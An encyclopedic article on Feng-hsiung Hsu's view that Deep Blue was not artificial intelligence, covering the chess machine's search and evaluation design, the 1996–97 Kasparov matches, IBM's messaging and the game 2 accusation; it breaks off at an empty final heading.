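# Feng-hsiung Hsu's denial that Deep Blue was artificial intelligence

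## What Hsu said about Deep Blue and artificial intelligence

Feng-hsiung Hsu, a Taiwanese-American computer scientist and electrical engineer, designed the chips of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. It was the first computer to win a match against a reigning champion under tournament rules. In an interview eight years later, Hsu said that Deep Blue was not artificial intelligence (AI) and that its builders had never meant it to be. AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people, and many people counted Deep Blue's win as a triumph for the field.

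Hsu's denial seems odd at first, because AI researchers had chosen chess as a test of their field almost from its beginning, and Deep Blue met the goal they had set. Herbert Simon, one of the field's pioneers, predicted in 1957 that a computer would surpass humans at chess within ten years. With Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, he proposed a successful chess machine as a milestone on the way to artificial intelligence. *A Match for All Seasons*, Chabris's (2002) review of Hsu's memoir, quotes their 1958 hope that such a machine would penetrate "to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

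### From ChipTest to Deep Blue

Hsu came to chess from hardware. He took a degree in electrical engineering at National Taiwan University, did two years of military service, and in 1982 went to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh to study chip design. In *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (Spicer, 2005), an interview for the Computer History Museum, he said that he became a computer scientist "purely by accident" and that "deep down inside I'm really an engineer". He first planned a thesis on a printer chip that could handle elaborate Chinese characters, a product he thought would sell.

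Hsu began working on computer chess in the summer of 1985, when Hans Berliner's group at Carnegie Mellon asked him to help with a circuit for Hitech, the chess machine it was building. Hitech used 64 chips to generate moves, one for each square of the board. Hsu worked out that a single chip could do the job, wrote to Berliner saying so, and fell out with him over it. He then spent a month in Taiwan deciding whether to build the chip himself. He recalled that he went ahead because it was "one shot at making history".

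The chip was meant to make search faster. Chess programs search by looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. Experiments with Belle, an earlier machine from Bell Laboratories, had shown that each extra ply (one move by one side) added about 200 points to a machine's chess rating. Belle was rated some 800 points below the world champion, a gap equivalent to four plies. Each ply multiplied the work by about six, so a machine roughly a thousand times as fast as Belle might match the champion. Hsu's accounts differ on whether he believed this. In 1997 he recalled realizing that a thousandfold speedup could beat the champion, but in 2005 he recalled that he and his office mates had thought speed alone would not be enough. Either way, he got involved because he wanted to know what would happen if someone made the machine much faster.

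Hsu and a few fellow students built ChipTest around the new chip, largely from parts left over from other projects. It scored half the points at its first computer championship in 1986 and won every game at the next one. Its successor, Deep Thought, was named after the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. In 1988 it beat Bent Larsen, a grandmaster and former contender for the world title. The following year, IBM hired Hsu and his teammate Murray Campbell to build a machine that could beat the world champion.

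Kasparov and Deep Blue played their first match in Philadelphia in February 1996. Deep Blue won the opening game, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. Hsu then designed a new chip, and the team brought in Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster, to play against the machine daily and look for its weaknesses. In the rematch, in New York in May 1997, Kasparov won the first game and lost the second. The next three games were draws, and Deep Blue won the sixth in 19 moves to take the match 3.5–2.5.

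### The record of his statements

*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), written while Deep Blue was still a plan, divided chess programmers into two camps. The "emulation camp" held that computers should play as humans do, perhaps by reasoning explicitly about their moves. The "engineering camp", whose machines did better from the 1970s on, held that what works for people may not work for computers. The paper said that Deep Thought "does not mimic human thought--it reaches the same ends by different means", but did not say whether that made it artificial intelligence. It allowed that a champion machine would change what people commonly mean by intelligence, because such a machine would suggest either that thinking can be modeled or that chess involves no thinking. Hsu had three co-authors, so the phrasing may not be his, but he kept the engineering view.

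Chung-Jen Tan, the Deep Blue team's manager, said "This chess project is not AI," a statement that is easy to misattribute to Hsu. Tan said it when *Scientific American* interviewed the team three weeks after the 1996 match (Horgan, 1996, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*). He reasoned that people call a problem AI until they understand it, and can then reduce it to an algorithm. Campbell, who was also present, counted calculation, intuition and pattern recognition among the elements of chess and called them traditional AI material, though he thought that playing chess had no bearing on whether computers can think.

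Hsu himself said nothing about AI in that interview. He came closest when Horgan asked about newspapers that compared Deep Blue to the machine that replaced John Henry, the railroad worker of American legend. Hsu replied that Deep Blue was "not just a simple tool like the steam engine". He went on to call the project "a big challenge from a computer science point of view", which suggests he meant that Deep Blue was hard to build, not that it was more than a tool. The magazine edited the transcript and left ellipses on both sides of the remark, so it is weak evidence of his views.

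After the 1997 victory, reporters pressed Hsu on the larger question of machine intelligence, but he declined to discuss it. "That's philosophy," he told the reporter of Outlook India's *The Man Who Beat Kasparov* when the conversation turned to computers and consciousness. "I deal with reality." The article also says that Deep Blue was as far from intelligence or consciousness as a doorbell, but that comparison is the reporter's. Hsu spoke casually about the machine. He said that Kasparov "knew more about chess than Deep Blue did" in 1996, which implies that the machine knew something about chess, and he explained an aggressive move in the fifth game of the rematch by saying that "Deep Blue didn't know who Garry was". An engineer can talk this way without holding any theory of a machine's mind. Hsu's refusal to discuss the question in 1997 was not a denial that Deep Blue was artificial intelligence.

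Hsu's memoir, *Behind Deep Blue*, appeared in 2002. On its page for the book, the publisher counts the project's goal, beating the best human players in a proper match, among the "oldest holy grails in artificial intelligence". The publisher's wording places the goal within AI without saying that the machine was intelligent.

Reviewers of Hsu's book described his attitude to AI in their own words. ianb104, in *Behind Deep Blue*, a reader's review for the technology site Slashdot, found his feeling toward AI "ambiguous" because he mainly pushed the hardware, which the reviewer counted as non-AI, but kept returning to the need for chess knowledge. Chabris, a psychologist and chess master, described him as skeptical of the pioneers' high-minded approach and curious whether faster machines would be enough "without trying to reach the core of anything". Armstrong, in *Man*, a notice in the *Christian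 Science Monitor*, wrote that the young Hsu was more interested in laser printers than in artificial intelligence, which fits what Hsu later said about his first thesis plan. None of these reviewers quotes a sentence from the book in which Hsu denies that Deep Blue was artificial intelligence. According to ianb104, the epilogue covers what happened after 1997, including a failed attempt to arrange another match.

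Princeton University Press reissued Hsu's memoir, *Behind Deep Blue* (Hsu, 2022), in May 2022, with a foreword by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and a new preface by Hsu. The publisher's description of the book calls the machine "one of the most famous advances in artificial intelligence" and mentions no objection from its designer. No explicit statement by Hsu about whether the machine was intelligent has turned up from the memoir or its new preface. The museum interview is the source for his flat denial in his own words.

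That interview took place on February 14, 2005, in Mountain View, California, when Hsu was working for Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. Spicer remarked that the public took Deep Blue for "some kind of transcendental giant brain" and asked about the gap between perception and reality. Hsu said that IBM had been careful not to call the machine artificial intelligence, adding, "We also emphasized this is not artificial intelligence, because that wasn't the intent." He said the aim had been to beat the world champion, whoever that was, and described the work this way: "We're just building something that does one computation really well."

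He then conceded, in a remark that people who cite the denial tend to leave out, "You can say it's intelligent, but it's a very limited domain." Deep Blue played chess well but could do nothing else. Kasparov had once played a match at the World Trade Center, and Hsu asked his interviewer to imagine Deep Blue playing there on September 11, 2001. Hsu said that Kasparov and the team would have run, while Deep Blue "would just sit there" and keep computing.

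Earlier in the conversation, Hsu had used the word "intelligence" differently. He said the team started out with the view that "we don't care about intelligence", only about speed, but when they set out to beat Kasparov they found that "you really need to put the intelligence in". He immediately explained that he meant chess knowledge that a grandmaster could tell the engineers and they could build into the machine. This is compatible, though barely, with his denial that Deep Blue was artificial intelligence, because the intelligence the team put in was something people already had. Asked whether fast search could produce an emergent intelligence of its own, he said that a large enough search may look intelligent at first glance, but the machine is "doing things very stupidly".

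Two years later, Hsu defended Deep Blue's method in the IEEE Spectrum article *Cracking Go* (2007). He described it as "brute force, basically", meaning that it relied on examining very many positions rather than judging which moves mattered. He wrote that early researchers from psychology and AI had wanted programs to mimic human thinking and that their programs stalled, while the "engineering school" let computers calculate and won. He also reported that critics had said after 1997 that the team tailored its methods to one narrowly defined problem.

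This was close to what Hsu himself had conceded in 2005, but he set out to answer it. He proposed building a champion Go machine by the same means, and pointed out that researchers were already applying brute force to protein folding and scheduling. The two positions are consistent if one separates the machine from the method. Deep Blue could only play chess, but Hsu thought heavy search would work on many other problems. He did not say in the article that success at Go would make the approach artificial intelligence.

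### Performer and toolmaker

Hsu preferred to describe the 1997 match in New York as a contest between people in two different roles, rather than between human and artificial intelligence. Kasparov was the performer, who had to find his moves at the board with the clock running. The IBM team were the toolmakers, who had done their work in the preceding months and years and had a machine play for them. *Library Journal* took these "two distinct roles" to be the book's account of the match, in a notice that the publisher quotes on its page for the memoir. In the museum interview, Spicer summarized the book as "man as performer versus man as toolmaker", and Hsu agreed, saying that the team had seen the match as "just people in a different role, playing against each other".

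The idea predates Hsu's memoir and appeared in the 1990 *Scientific American* article, which ended with the prediction that a match against Kasparov would test "collective human effort" against the ablest individuals, not reveal whether machines can think. In 1996, Tan said that the first match was one person using a brain against many people using a tool. The computer scientist Tony Hoare took the idea furthest in *King toppled by knights in the quest for computing holy grail* (2003), where he read the memoir as the story of one practiced human team beating another, with both teams using computers to prepare but only one using a computer during play.

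There is good evidence that people contributed to Deep Blue's play. Benjamin in effect coached the machine, taking back his own moves until he found one that exposed a fault, which the engineers then worked on. People also made decisions during the games. When Kasparov offered a draw at move 23 of the fifth game in 1996, the rules left the answer to Deep Blue's operators. They refused, and Kasparov won the game.

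Hsu's toolmaker account also explains how he experienced the result. Spectators in New York booed the team when it entered the auditorium after one of the games, and he thought they did so because they saw the match as man against machine. When the team later received the Fredkin Prize, an award for the first computer to beat the world champion, the audience included many AI researchers, who stood and applauded. They evidently felt the achievement had something to do with their field. The toolmaker account credits the builders with the win, but a toolmaker could in principle make an intelligent tool, so Hsu's denial has to rest on what he said about the project and the machine.

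In 2005, Hsu said that Deep Blue's builders intended to beat the world champion, not to create artificial intelligence. He also said that the machine played by carrying out one kind of computation very well, and that whatever ability it had was limited to chess.

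## How far "brute force" describes the machine

Hsu said search was the one computation Deep Blue did really well, and he later called its method "brute force, basically". Strictly, brute force means examining every legal move to a given depth, which describes Deep Blue only in part. It searched broadly to about twelve plies, but it also searched much further along selected lines, and its builders put a great deal of human chess knowledge into how it scored positions.

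### How a chess program chooses a move

Chess programs follow a design that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. Hsu (1999) explains it in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* by starting with a hypothetical computer that could follow every line of play to the end of the game. It would need only three scores: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Using a procedure called minimax, it would work backward from the final positions, taking the highest available score on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's.

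No computer can search the full tree of moves and replies in chess, because it would contain about 10⁶⁰ positions. A chess program therefore stops after a certain number of plies and applies an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without looking further ahead. Scores are usually measured in pawns, so +1 means the machine is about one pawn better off.

Suppose that the machine has two possible moves, A and B, and that the opponent has two replies to each.

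| Machine's move | Opponent's reply | Score for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +3 |
| A | A2 | +1 |
| B | B1 | −2 |
| B | B2 | not examined |

The opponent would answer A with A2, so A is worth +1. The machine then examines B and finds that B1 would leave it two pawns down. Since the opponent can choose B1, B is worth at most −2, which makes A the better move. The machine can skip B2, even if B2 would have scored +9. This method is called alpha-beta search, and it skips lines of play that cannot change the choice of move.

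The saving depends on the order in which the machine considers moves. If it had started with B, it would have had to score all four positions. According to Hsu, alpha-beta search with good ordering lets a program look roughly twice as deep as plain minimax. He estimated in IEEE Spectrum that a 12-ply search with 38 legal moves at each turn would cover about 10¹⁹ positions, and that alpha-beta search cuts this to about 4 billion. The method still counts as brute force because it leads to the same choice as examining every position.

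### The thousandfold conjecture

Hsu's original idea, that a machine a thousand times as fast as Belle might match the world champion, depended on how much more computation each extra ply required. In his interview with Spicer, he almost certainly said six times as much, and then explained the factor of 1,000 as "six to the fourth". The transcript has "a factor of 600 times in speed" and, soon afterward, "6? 4 times". At 600 times per ply, four more plies would require about 130 billion times the computation, rather than about 1,000.

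If each additional ply multiplies the number of positions by six, a thousandfold speedup adds slightly less than four plies (log 1,000 ÷ log 6 ≈ 3.9), or about 770 of the 800 rating points that Belle lacked. Hsu's other figures also imply a factor of about six. Alpha-beta search reduces the effective number of choices at each turn to about the square root of 38, which is 6.2. In 1999 he wrote that four plies multiply the number of positions by about a thousand, or 5.6 per ply.

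The machine that beat Kasparov closely matched the one in this calculation. Belle searched about 160,000 positions per second and looked eight plies ahead. Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches, roughly 800 times as many, and looked about twelve plies ahead.

The extra depth was less certain to bring the expected strength. The calculation assumed that each ply would keep adding 200 points up to the champion's level, although Belle's results suggested that the gains shrank as play improved. In his conference slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu plotted rating against search depth and then warned, "Speed alone might not be enough". In 2007 he called the conjecture "partly true". Deeper search had continued to improve the machine's play, but so had a better evaluation function and more selective search.

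The 1996 match had shown that speed was not enough. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) repeated IBM's statement that the 1997 machine was twice as fast as its predecessor, at roughly 200 million positions per second. On those figures, the 1996 version was about 600 times as fast as Belle, yet it lost to Kasparov 4–2. By Hsu's arithmetic, doubling the speed adds about 0.4 of a ply, or some 80 rating points. The team had also changed much more than the speed, and two six-game matches are too few to show how much each change contributed.

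### The 1997 machine

Campbell, Hsu and their IBM colleague Joseph Hoane described the finished design in a 2002 paper, *Deep Blue*. The machine had 30 processors and 480 of Hsu's chess chips, with 16 chips attached to each processor. It searched in three layers. In a 12-ply search, one processor examined the first four plies, which produced about a thousand positions. All 30 processors divided these among themselves and searched four plies further, which produced about a million. The chips then searched the last four plies. The processors covered two thirds of the depth but handled less than 1 percent of the positions, so the team could program elaborate rules for that part of the search without slowing the machine down.

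Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. An ordinary computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on a single position. Together the chips had a theoretical peak of about a billion positions per second, but the machine never sustained that, partly because communicating and dividing up the work took time. Hsu gave the sustained speed as 200 million. The 2002 paper's average of 126 million, for longer searches, is a better guide to the machine's speed during the match. In three minutes, its full-width search, which was broad rather than limited to selected lines, reached an average depth of 12.2 plies.

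At 126 million positions per second, Deep Blue could search about 23 billion positions in three minutes. No human player could do anything similar, and "brute force" is a fair description of this part of the machine's work.

### What the label leaves out

The team designed Deep Blue to search some lines more deeply than others, using search extensions. These were mostly forcing lines, in which a threat leaves the opponent few sensible replies, and in the 1997 match they could run to about 40 plies. Unlike a strictly brute-force search, the machine was therefore using rules about which moves mattered.

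The chips also searched past the last regular ply when captures or certain checks were available, so that the machine did not score a position halfway through an exchange of pieces. This technique, quiescence search, is standard in chess programs. Hsu cited an early measurement in which a program that used it played as well as one that searched four plies deeper without it. Quiescence search usually multiplied the number of positions by only two to four, whereas four more plies could multiply it by a thousand. A program could therefore gain as much from choosing which lines to extend as from a large increase in speed.

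Deep Blue may not have examined every legal move even within its regular depth. Hsu wrote in 1999 that the revised chip supported pruning "irrelevant chess moves" in the last few plies before quiescence search. In 2005 he told Spicer that Deep Blue did not prune, but he was comparing it with commercial programs, which pruned heavily. Deep Blue did not use null-move pruning, a powerful shortcut that Campbell had helped invent.

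The evaluation function contained still more human judgment. The 2002 paper counts over 8,000 features, while Hsu recalled "something like 3,000 terms" in 2005, possibly because he was counting differently. The features included trapped pieces, pawn structure and king safety. Before the king castled (moved to shelter beside a rook), the chip scored how safe the king would be on each side of the board and in the center, then combined the three scores according to how easily the king could castle and which place was safest. The more detailed part of the evaluation took up nearly half of the chip's core.

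Between the two matches, the team worked mostly on evaluation. Hsu estimated that more work on the software could have made the machine two to four times as fast, but the team chose to work on its chess knowledge because, he explained, people learn during a match and computers hardly do. In 1984 the chess master David Levy had beaten Cray Blitz, a program of comparable strength, 4–0 by exploiting its typical weaknesses. Kasparov did much the same in 1996, winning the last two games after being level with Deep Blue through four. "Computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice," Hsu wrote. He set out to fit as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible onto the new chip and put speed second.

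Much of this knowledge came from Joel Benjamin, who had worked on the machine full-time since August 1996. Beginners learn from chess books to put a rook on an open file, a column of the board with no pawns in the way, but the opponent can often do the same and exchange the rooks. Benjamin showed the team that it can be better to line up pieces on a file that is still closed, then open it at the best moment. Hsu built a bonus for this into the chip, and he thought it influenced the second game of the rematch.

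The team also compared the machine's choices with moves that grandmasters had played. The usual score for controlling an open file turned out to be almost useless for predicting those moves. The engineers tried automatic tuning, but Hsu said that it gave only a hint about what was wrong. They had to work out for themselves that the machine also needed to consider whether its pieces could use the file to get into the opponent's position.

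An accidental test suggests that the design of Deep Blue's chip gave it a large advantage even without its speed. Early in 1997, a hardware bug and a reduced clock speed left a single chip running at 7 to 14 percent of its normal rate, about as fast as the best commercial chess program on a personal computer. It won all ten games it played against two of the top commercial programs. Its advantage must have come from something other than speed, though the test does not separate the effects of its evaluation function from those of its search rules. Hsu cautioned that such results were a poor measure of the chip's true playing strength, because it kept exploiting the same weaknesses in its opponents.

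Hsu later played down the evaluation function. In 1999 he thought it was probably more complicated than any in the published literature, but in 2007 he wrote that it was probably "no better than a middling amateur's ability to grade a single position". He said Deep Blue played well because it graded 200 million positions, and he called this "substitution of search for judgment" the essence of brute force. Both assessments can be right, since a formula with thousands of features may still judge a position less well than a strong player. But search did not fully replace judgment, because the machine still needed better judgment to beat Kasparov, and the team spent more than a year improving it.

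### The knight sacrifice in game 6

The last game of the 1997 match shows how search, evaluation and stored knowledge worked together. On his seventh move, Kasparov attacked one of Deep Blue's knights with a pawn. Deep Blue could have retreated the knight, but used it to take a pawn two squares in front of Kasparov's king, where Kasparov could capture it. A knight is usually counted as three points and a pawn as one, so Deep Blue was giving up two points for an attack.

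Hsu told Spicer that Deep Blue kept attacking because its evaluation function put it about a point ahead in the resulting position, which means that it valued the attack at roughly three points. An International Master later tried the same position against commercial programs, and Hsu said that they all lost. Their evaluation functions gave too little weight to king safety, so they took a pawn back at the first opportunity and gave up the attack. Hsu thought that even the 1996 version of Deep Blue would have lost from there.

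Shortly before the match, a tuning process indicated that the king-safety scores should be higher, and the team raised them so far that they reached an upper limit. The machine then scored very bad and extremely bad king positions the same, and Hsu blamed this for a questionable decision in the first game.

The knight sacrifice itself, however, seems to have come from Deep Blue's opening book, a store of prepared moves that the machine could play without searching, rather than from the king-safety scores. Three accounts agree that people supplied the move. Lichess' *Kasparov's ruin* reports that the programmers had added this exact variation the day before the game, so that Deep Blue did not consider any other move. Chessdom says that the team added it on the day of the game. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who commentated on the match, wrote in his notes that the machine "was told to sacrifice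 a Knight".

Hsu's recollections are compatible with this. He said that the team had seen the same position about two months before the match, asked a grandmaster to look at it and checked how Deep Blue scored it. They could have done that and still added the line to the opening book at the last minute. In the interview, he explained why the machine scored the position highly and kept attacking, but did not say that it found the sacrifice by searching during the game.

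The sacrifice was also well known to chess players. The Spectator (1997) noted that a 1989 openings manual co-written by Kasparov had condemned the pawn move that allowed it. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, Kasparov knew he might provoke the sacrifice but assumed the line was not in Deep Blue's opening book. Schaeffer and Plaat, writing soon after the match, thought it more likely that he had played two moves in the wrong order. In either case, Deep Blue began its winning attack with a move that people already knew, then continued it using search and its king-safety scores.

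### The forecast for Go

In 1999, Hsu wrote that Go might remain well beyond a computer's reach in the near future. By 2007, he believed that a machine using Deep Blue's method could play at world-champion level within ten years. Go is much harder to search than chess because a player has about 200 possible moves at a typical turn. To address this, Hsu proposed adding null-move pruning, which Deep Blue had left out. With this technique, the program lets the opponent move twice in a row and stops searching if the position still looks good. He calculated that a machine no faster than Deep Blue could then look 12 plies ahead in Go.

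Scoring the positions was a bigger obstacle. To score a position, a Go program has to work out which stones the opponent could still capture. Hsu estimated that this might take a search of up to a million positions for every position scored. He proposed a machine about a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He expected a hundredfold gain from putting a faster version of the whole machine on one chip, another from using 480 such chips, and a third from ten years of progress in chip manufacturing.

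Other Go programmers avoided this kind of evaluation. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* describes Monte Carlo tree search, which in its simplest form plays out random moves instead of using a formula to score a position. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, the program that finally beat the top players, combined tree search with neural networks, which learn patterns from examples. One network selected promising moves and another predicted who would win. The Chess Programming Wiki notes that DeepMind trained the networks on 30 million moves from games between human experts. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1.

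Hsu was right that a machine would master Go within ten years, but wrong about how. He had expected to make up for a lack of learned judgment with a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. AlphaGo still searched ahead, but it relied on learned judgment both to pick the moves worth examining and to estimate who was winning.

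## How IBM and Kasparov described the machine

While Hsu's team prepared the machine for the 1997 match, IBM, which paid for it, was telling the public that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. IBM's match website carried live moves, commentary and a list of common questions, where the company answered "no" to the question of whether Deep Blue used AI.

The computer scientist Richard Korf recorded this answer and argued against it in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, a paper for a 1997 workshop on the match. He quoted only one word of the answer, but wrote that the rest seemed to equate AI with the simulation of human intelligence. By that standard IBM was right, since Deep Blue did not choose its moves as people do, but Korf thought the standard far too narrow.

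Joseph Hoane, the programmer on Hsu's team, gave a similar answer in May 1997. A questioner asked how much of his work had gone into artificial intelligence "in emulating human thought". Hoane said none, and added, "It is not an artificial intelligence project in any way." The columnist Charles Krauthammer quoted him in the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997). Hoane's denial was broader than the question, but his reason was that the machine played "through sheer speed of calculation". A year earlier he had told Horgan that techniques for mimicking human judgment had "failed miserably". The website and Hoane's remarks support Hsu's later recollection that IBM was careful about the label.

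### What IBM promoted instead

IBM presented Deep Blue as a demonstration of parallel computing, in which many processors work on parts of a problem at the same time. In the 1996 interview with Horgan, Tan said that chess was one of several projects through which IBM was learning to solve complex problems this way, and that the team would stop once it could learn nothing more from chess. Marcy Holle, an IBM public relations manager who sat in, called chess "the perfect model" for understanding parallel processing and then applying it elsewhere.

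IBM also had a commercial interest in Deep Blue. The machine ran on an RS/6000 SP, a standard IBM system to which the team had added Hsu's chips, and IndustryWeek reported that similar systems were doing scientific and commercial work at more than 2,800 sites. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, IBM estimated that the free publicity was worth over $250 million for the 1996 match and $500 million for the rematch.

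Korf suspected that IBM avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because it had become "tainted". Researchers had promised a champion chess machine within ten years almost continuously since about 1960, and he thought the name sounded boastful. A company that used the matches for marketing would want to avoid such a term. Korf also noted that IBM gave some credit to "expert systems", programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists, and cited Deep Blue's opening book as an example. He objected that the book was only a table of moves, and guessed that IBM used the term because the public found it more palatable.

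This is Korf's inference, and he cited no IBM document or employee to support it. The engineers' own remarks suggest a simpler explanation, that they took AI to mean imitating human thought and knew they had not done so. Tan had said in 1996 that the project was not AI, well before anyone needed a public position for the rematch. Both explanations could be true, because IBM's marketers could have welcomed an answer that its engineers believed.

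According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page on the company's history site, the win heralded a future in which supercomputers and artificial intelligence "could simulate human thinking". IBM still attributes the machine's strength to brute force and does not claim that Deep Blue itself thought like a person. But it now presents the win as a step toward simulating human thought, which in 1997 it had apparently treated as something Deep Blue did not do. Korf's explanation would predict such a change once companies wanted the AI label. Different employees, writing decades apart, may also have meant different things by the term.

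### Kasparov's first impressions

After beating Deep Thought in 1989, Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books and write the best plays, and that this was impossible. Hoekenga (2007) quotes the remark in *Mind over Machine*, a thesis on the Deep Blue match and its influence.

Kasparov's most striking descriptions of Deep Blue come from 1996, when he won the match. In the first game, the machine pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily capture it. Strong players make this kind of sacrifice to get a better position later, without calculating exactly how it will help. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, an article for TIME after the match, Kasparov wrote that he "could smell" this new intelligence across the table.

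In the same article, Kasparov explained that Deep Blue had calculated every line far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back six moves later, so in its calculations the move was not a sacrifice. He asked whether a move that he would have made for completely different reasons could count as intelligent, and left the question open. The discovery reassured him. For the rest of the match he avoided giving the machine anything concrete to calculate, and it played without a plan. He concluded that he had seen some signs of intelligence, but of "a weird kind, an inefficient, inflexible kind".

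Kasparov's remark that Deep Blue played "like God" also dates from 1996 at the latest, because Campbell quoted it to Horgan three weeks after that year's match. In the fuller version, which Spicer read to Hsu from his memoir, Kasparov said this only of "certain kinds of position", in which he said the machine saw very deeply. In the same remark he said that the team had converted quantity into quality, which TIME also reported in its coverage of the 1996 match.

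Hsu thought Kasparov's comparison with God was about calculation and referred partly to endgame databases, which store perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left, and partly to the machine's technical accuracy. After the first match, Kasparov visited IBM's laboratory and tried out a bishop sacrifice he had considered during one of the games but rejected. Deep Blue answered with lines he had not foreseen during the game, and Hsu recalled that Kasparov was "really happy" not to have risked it.

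### The last move of game 1

Kasparov won the first game of the 1997 rematch comfortably, but Deep Blue's final move puzzled his team. Its position was already lost when it moved a rook to the far end of the board, where the rook did nothing to stop Kasparov's advancing pawns. The game ended after he pushed one of them again.

According to ianb104's review of Hsu's memoir, a bug caused the rook move. Kasparov's team spent the night looking for a reason and decided that Deep Blue had rejected the natural move because it had calculated a very distant checkmate.

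Distillations, a history of science magazine, describes a fault of this kind and credits the explanation to Campbell. The developers had added a safeguard to keep Deep Blue playing if it could not work out the best move, and the safeguard produced an illogical move. The magazine calls that move a sacrifice, but the rook move in game 1 was not a sacrifice, so the magazine may have combined two incidents.

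The writer Nate Silver went further than ianb104, arguing in *The Signal and the Noise* that the rook move convinced Kasparov of the machine's depth and so led to his defeat in the match. Kasparov rejected this in his 2017 book, *Deep Thinking*. *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017) summarizes his view: he dismissed the move as the sort of inexplicable thing computers do when they are losing, and said the second game was what damaged his state of mind. His team could have been impressed by the move even if he was not. But Kasparov was writing twenty years later, and Hsu had worked for the other side, so neither is an ideal witness to what Kasparov thought that night.

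### Game 2

The next day Kasparov, playing Black, aimed for a closed position, in which locked pawns keep the two sides' pieces apart. Computers usually played such positions badly because there was little to calculate. But the game score in the Chess Programming Wiki shows that Deep Blue built up steadily on the left edge of the board. It advanced its pawn there on move 19, had both rooks lined up behind it by move 25, and did not open the file until move 36, when it exchanged pawns.

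Deep Blue then had a chance to win material by moving its queen into Kasparov's position. Hoekenga writes that Kasparov had offered a pawn, expecting the machine to take it and give him time to recover. On move 37, Deep Blue instead placed a bishop in front of his central pawn, which stopped the pawn from advancing and left him with almost no active play. The move, Be4 in chess notation, became the center of the dispute. Kasparov said that only the world's top players could have found it.

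Kasparov resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move. By the next day, players on the internet had found that he could have drawn by perpetual check, a series of checks that the opponent cannot escape. Schaeffer and Plaat report that his team told him at lunch. He thought for five minutes, then agreed that he had missed the draw. He later explained in TIME that he had trusted the machine not to overlook such a draw.

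Chabris wrote in *Brave New Chess World* that the game shocked even Deep Blue's developers. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that few people would have guessed the computer was playing White if they had seen the moves without the players' names.

### The accusation and the printouts

While answering questions in the auditorium after the third game, Kasparov made public his suspicion that human players might have been making moves for Deep Blue. He could not see how one machine could find the bishop move and then miss what he called an easy draw. He also spoke of the "hand of God", which Krauthammer took as a hint that a programmer had altered the machine's instructions during the game. The comparison with God in 1996, by contrast, had been praise for the machine. Campbell said that the accusation made him livid.

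Kasparov asked for printouts of Deep Blue's analysis, and IBM refused. Benjamin later said this was because a human opponent would not have to reveal every variation he had considered during a match. This was a fair point about competition, but the refusal meant that nobody outside IBM could check what had happened until the match was over.

Accounts of what IBM released afterward conflict. Hoekenga writes that the company gave Kasparov the printouts the day after the match. Kasparov complained about two weeks later, in a TIME article quoted by Schaeffer and Plaat, that he still did not have the "complete printouts". Collins, summarizing *Deep Thinking*, says that IBM did not make the logs available. The log of game 2 eventually circulated, since the Chess Programming Wiki lists a June 2003 forum post titled after it.

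Kasparov could not have fully answered his question from the logs anyway. He complained that they showed which lines the machine had considered but not why it chose one. Tan had told Horgan in 1996 that Deep Blue printed only its main line, because nobody could record and read the 20 billion positions behind a move. Rerunning the position was not a reliable test either. Hsu explained in the same interview that the processors did not always divide the work the same way, so the same program on the same hardware could choose a different move.

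Kasparov had better grounds for complaining about the arrangements. IBM was his opponent as well as the organizer and sponsor, and Schaeffer and Plaat pointed out that it paid all the supposedly impartial people involved. They did not question anyone's integrity, and noted that the same arrangement had not troubled Kasparov when he won in 1996. Much later, he told the chess journalist Peter Doggers in *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue* that the machine had crashed more than once during play and that no observer could know what its operators did when they restarted it. He also blamed himself for signing a contract that promised access to Deep Blue's games only from official competitions, because it had not played in any.

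### How a machine could have played the moves

The chess programmers found game 2 impressive but not mysterious. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that Deep Blue first preferred the queen move, which won material. As it searched deeper, it found lines that gave Kasparov strong play in return, and its score for the move fell. It kept searching for about 15 minutes, five times its usual allowance, and chose the bishop move, which kept its advantage without giving him those chances. Deep Blue could search deeply enough to find all of these lines.

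The perpetual check lay slightly beyond that depth, so the contrast that baffled Kasparov is roughly what one should expect from a machine that searches almost everything up to a certain point and nothing past it. Hsu's memoir apparently gives a different reason for the missed draw. Doggers told Kasparov that Hsu had attributed it to a bug, which would not involve human intervention either.

Hsu told Spicer that an earlier part of the game showed the effect of the chip's bonus for keeping a file closed until the best moment to open it. He said the long defense "psychologically drained" Kasparov. The bonus explains why the machine seemed to have a patient plan between moves 19 and 36, but not the bishop move, which the search explains better.

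Kasparov's accusation that a person had stepped in depended on the assumption that no machine could play this way. The game itself put that assumption in doubt, and he had no separate evidence of interference. Krauthammer and Hoekenga both say there was none. In 1996, Kasparov had already seen a pawn move that looked human turn out to be the product of calculation. He worked out how the machine had done it that time, but in 1997, without the printouts and with the match still undecided, he suspected human involvement.

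Kasparov was partly right, since a grandmaster's judgment did shape the machine's play. Benjamin had supplied it months before, and the engineers had turned it into numbers on a chip. Hsu told Spicer that both sides "always had men behind it", working on different timelines, in line with his description of the match as a contest between a performer and toolmakers. The accusation and Hsu's defense therefore both trace whatever judgment Deep Blue showed to people, and they differ over whether those people acted before the game or during it.

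### Kasparov's later view

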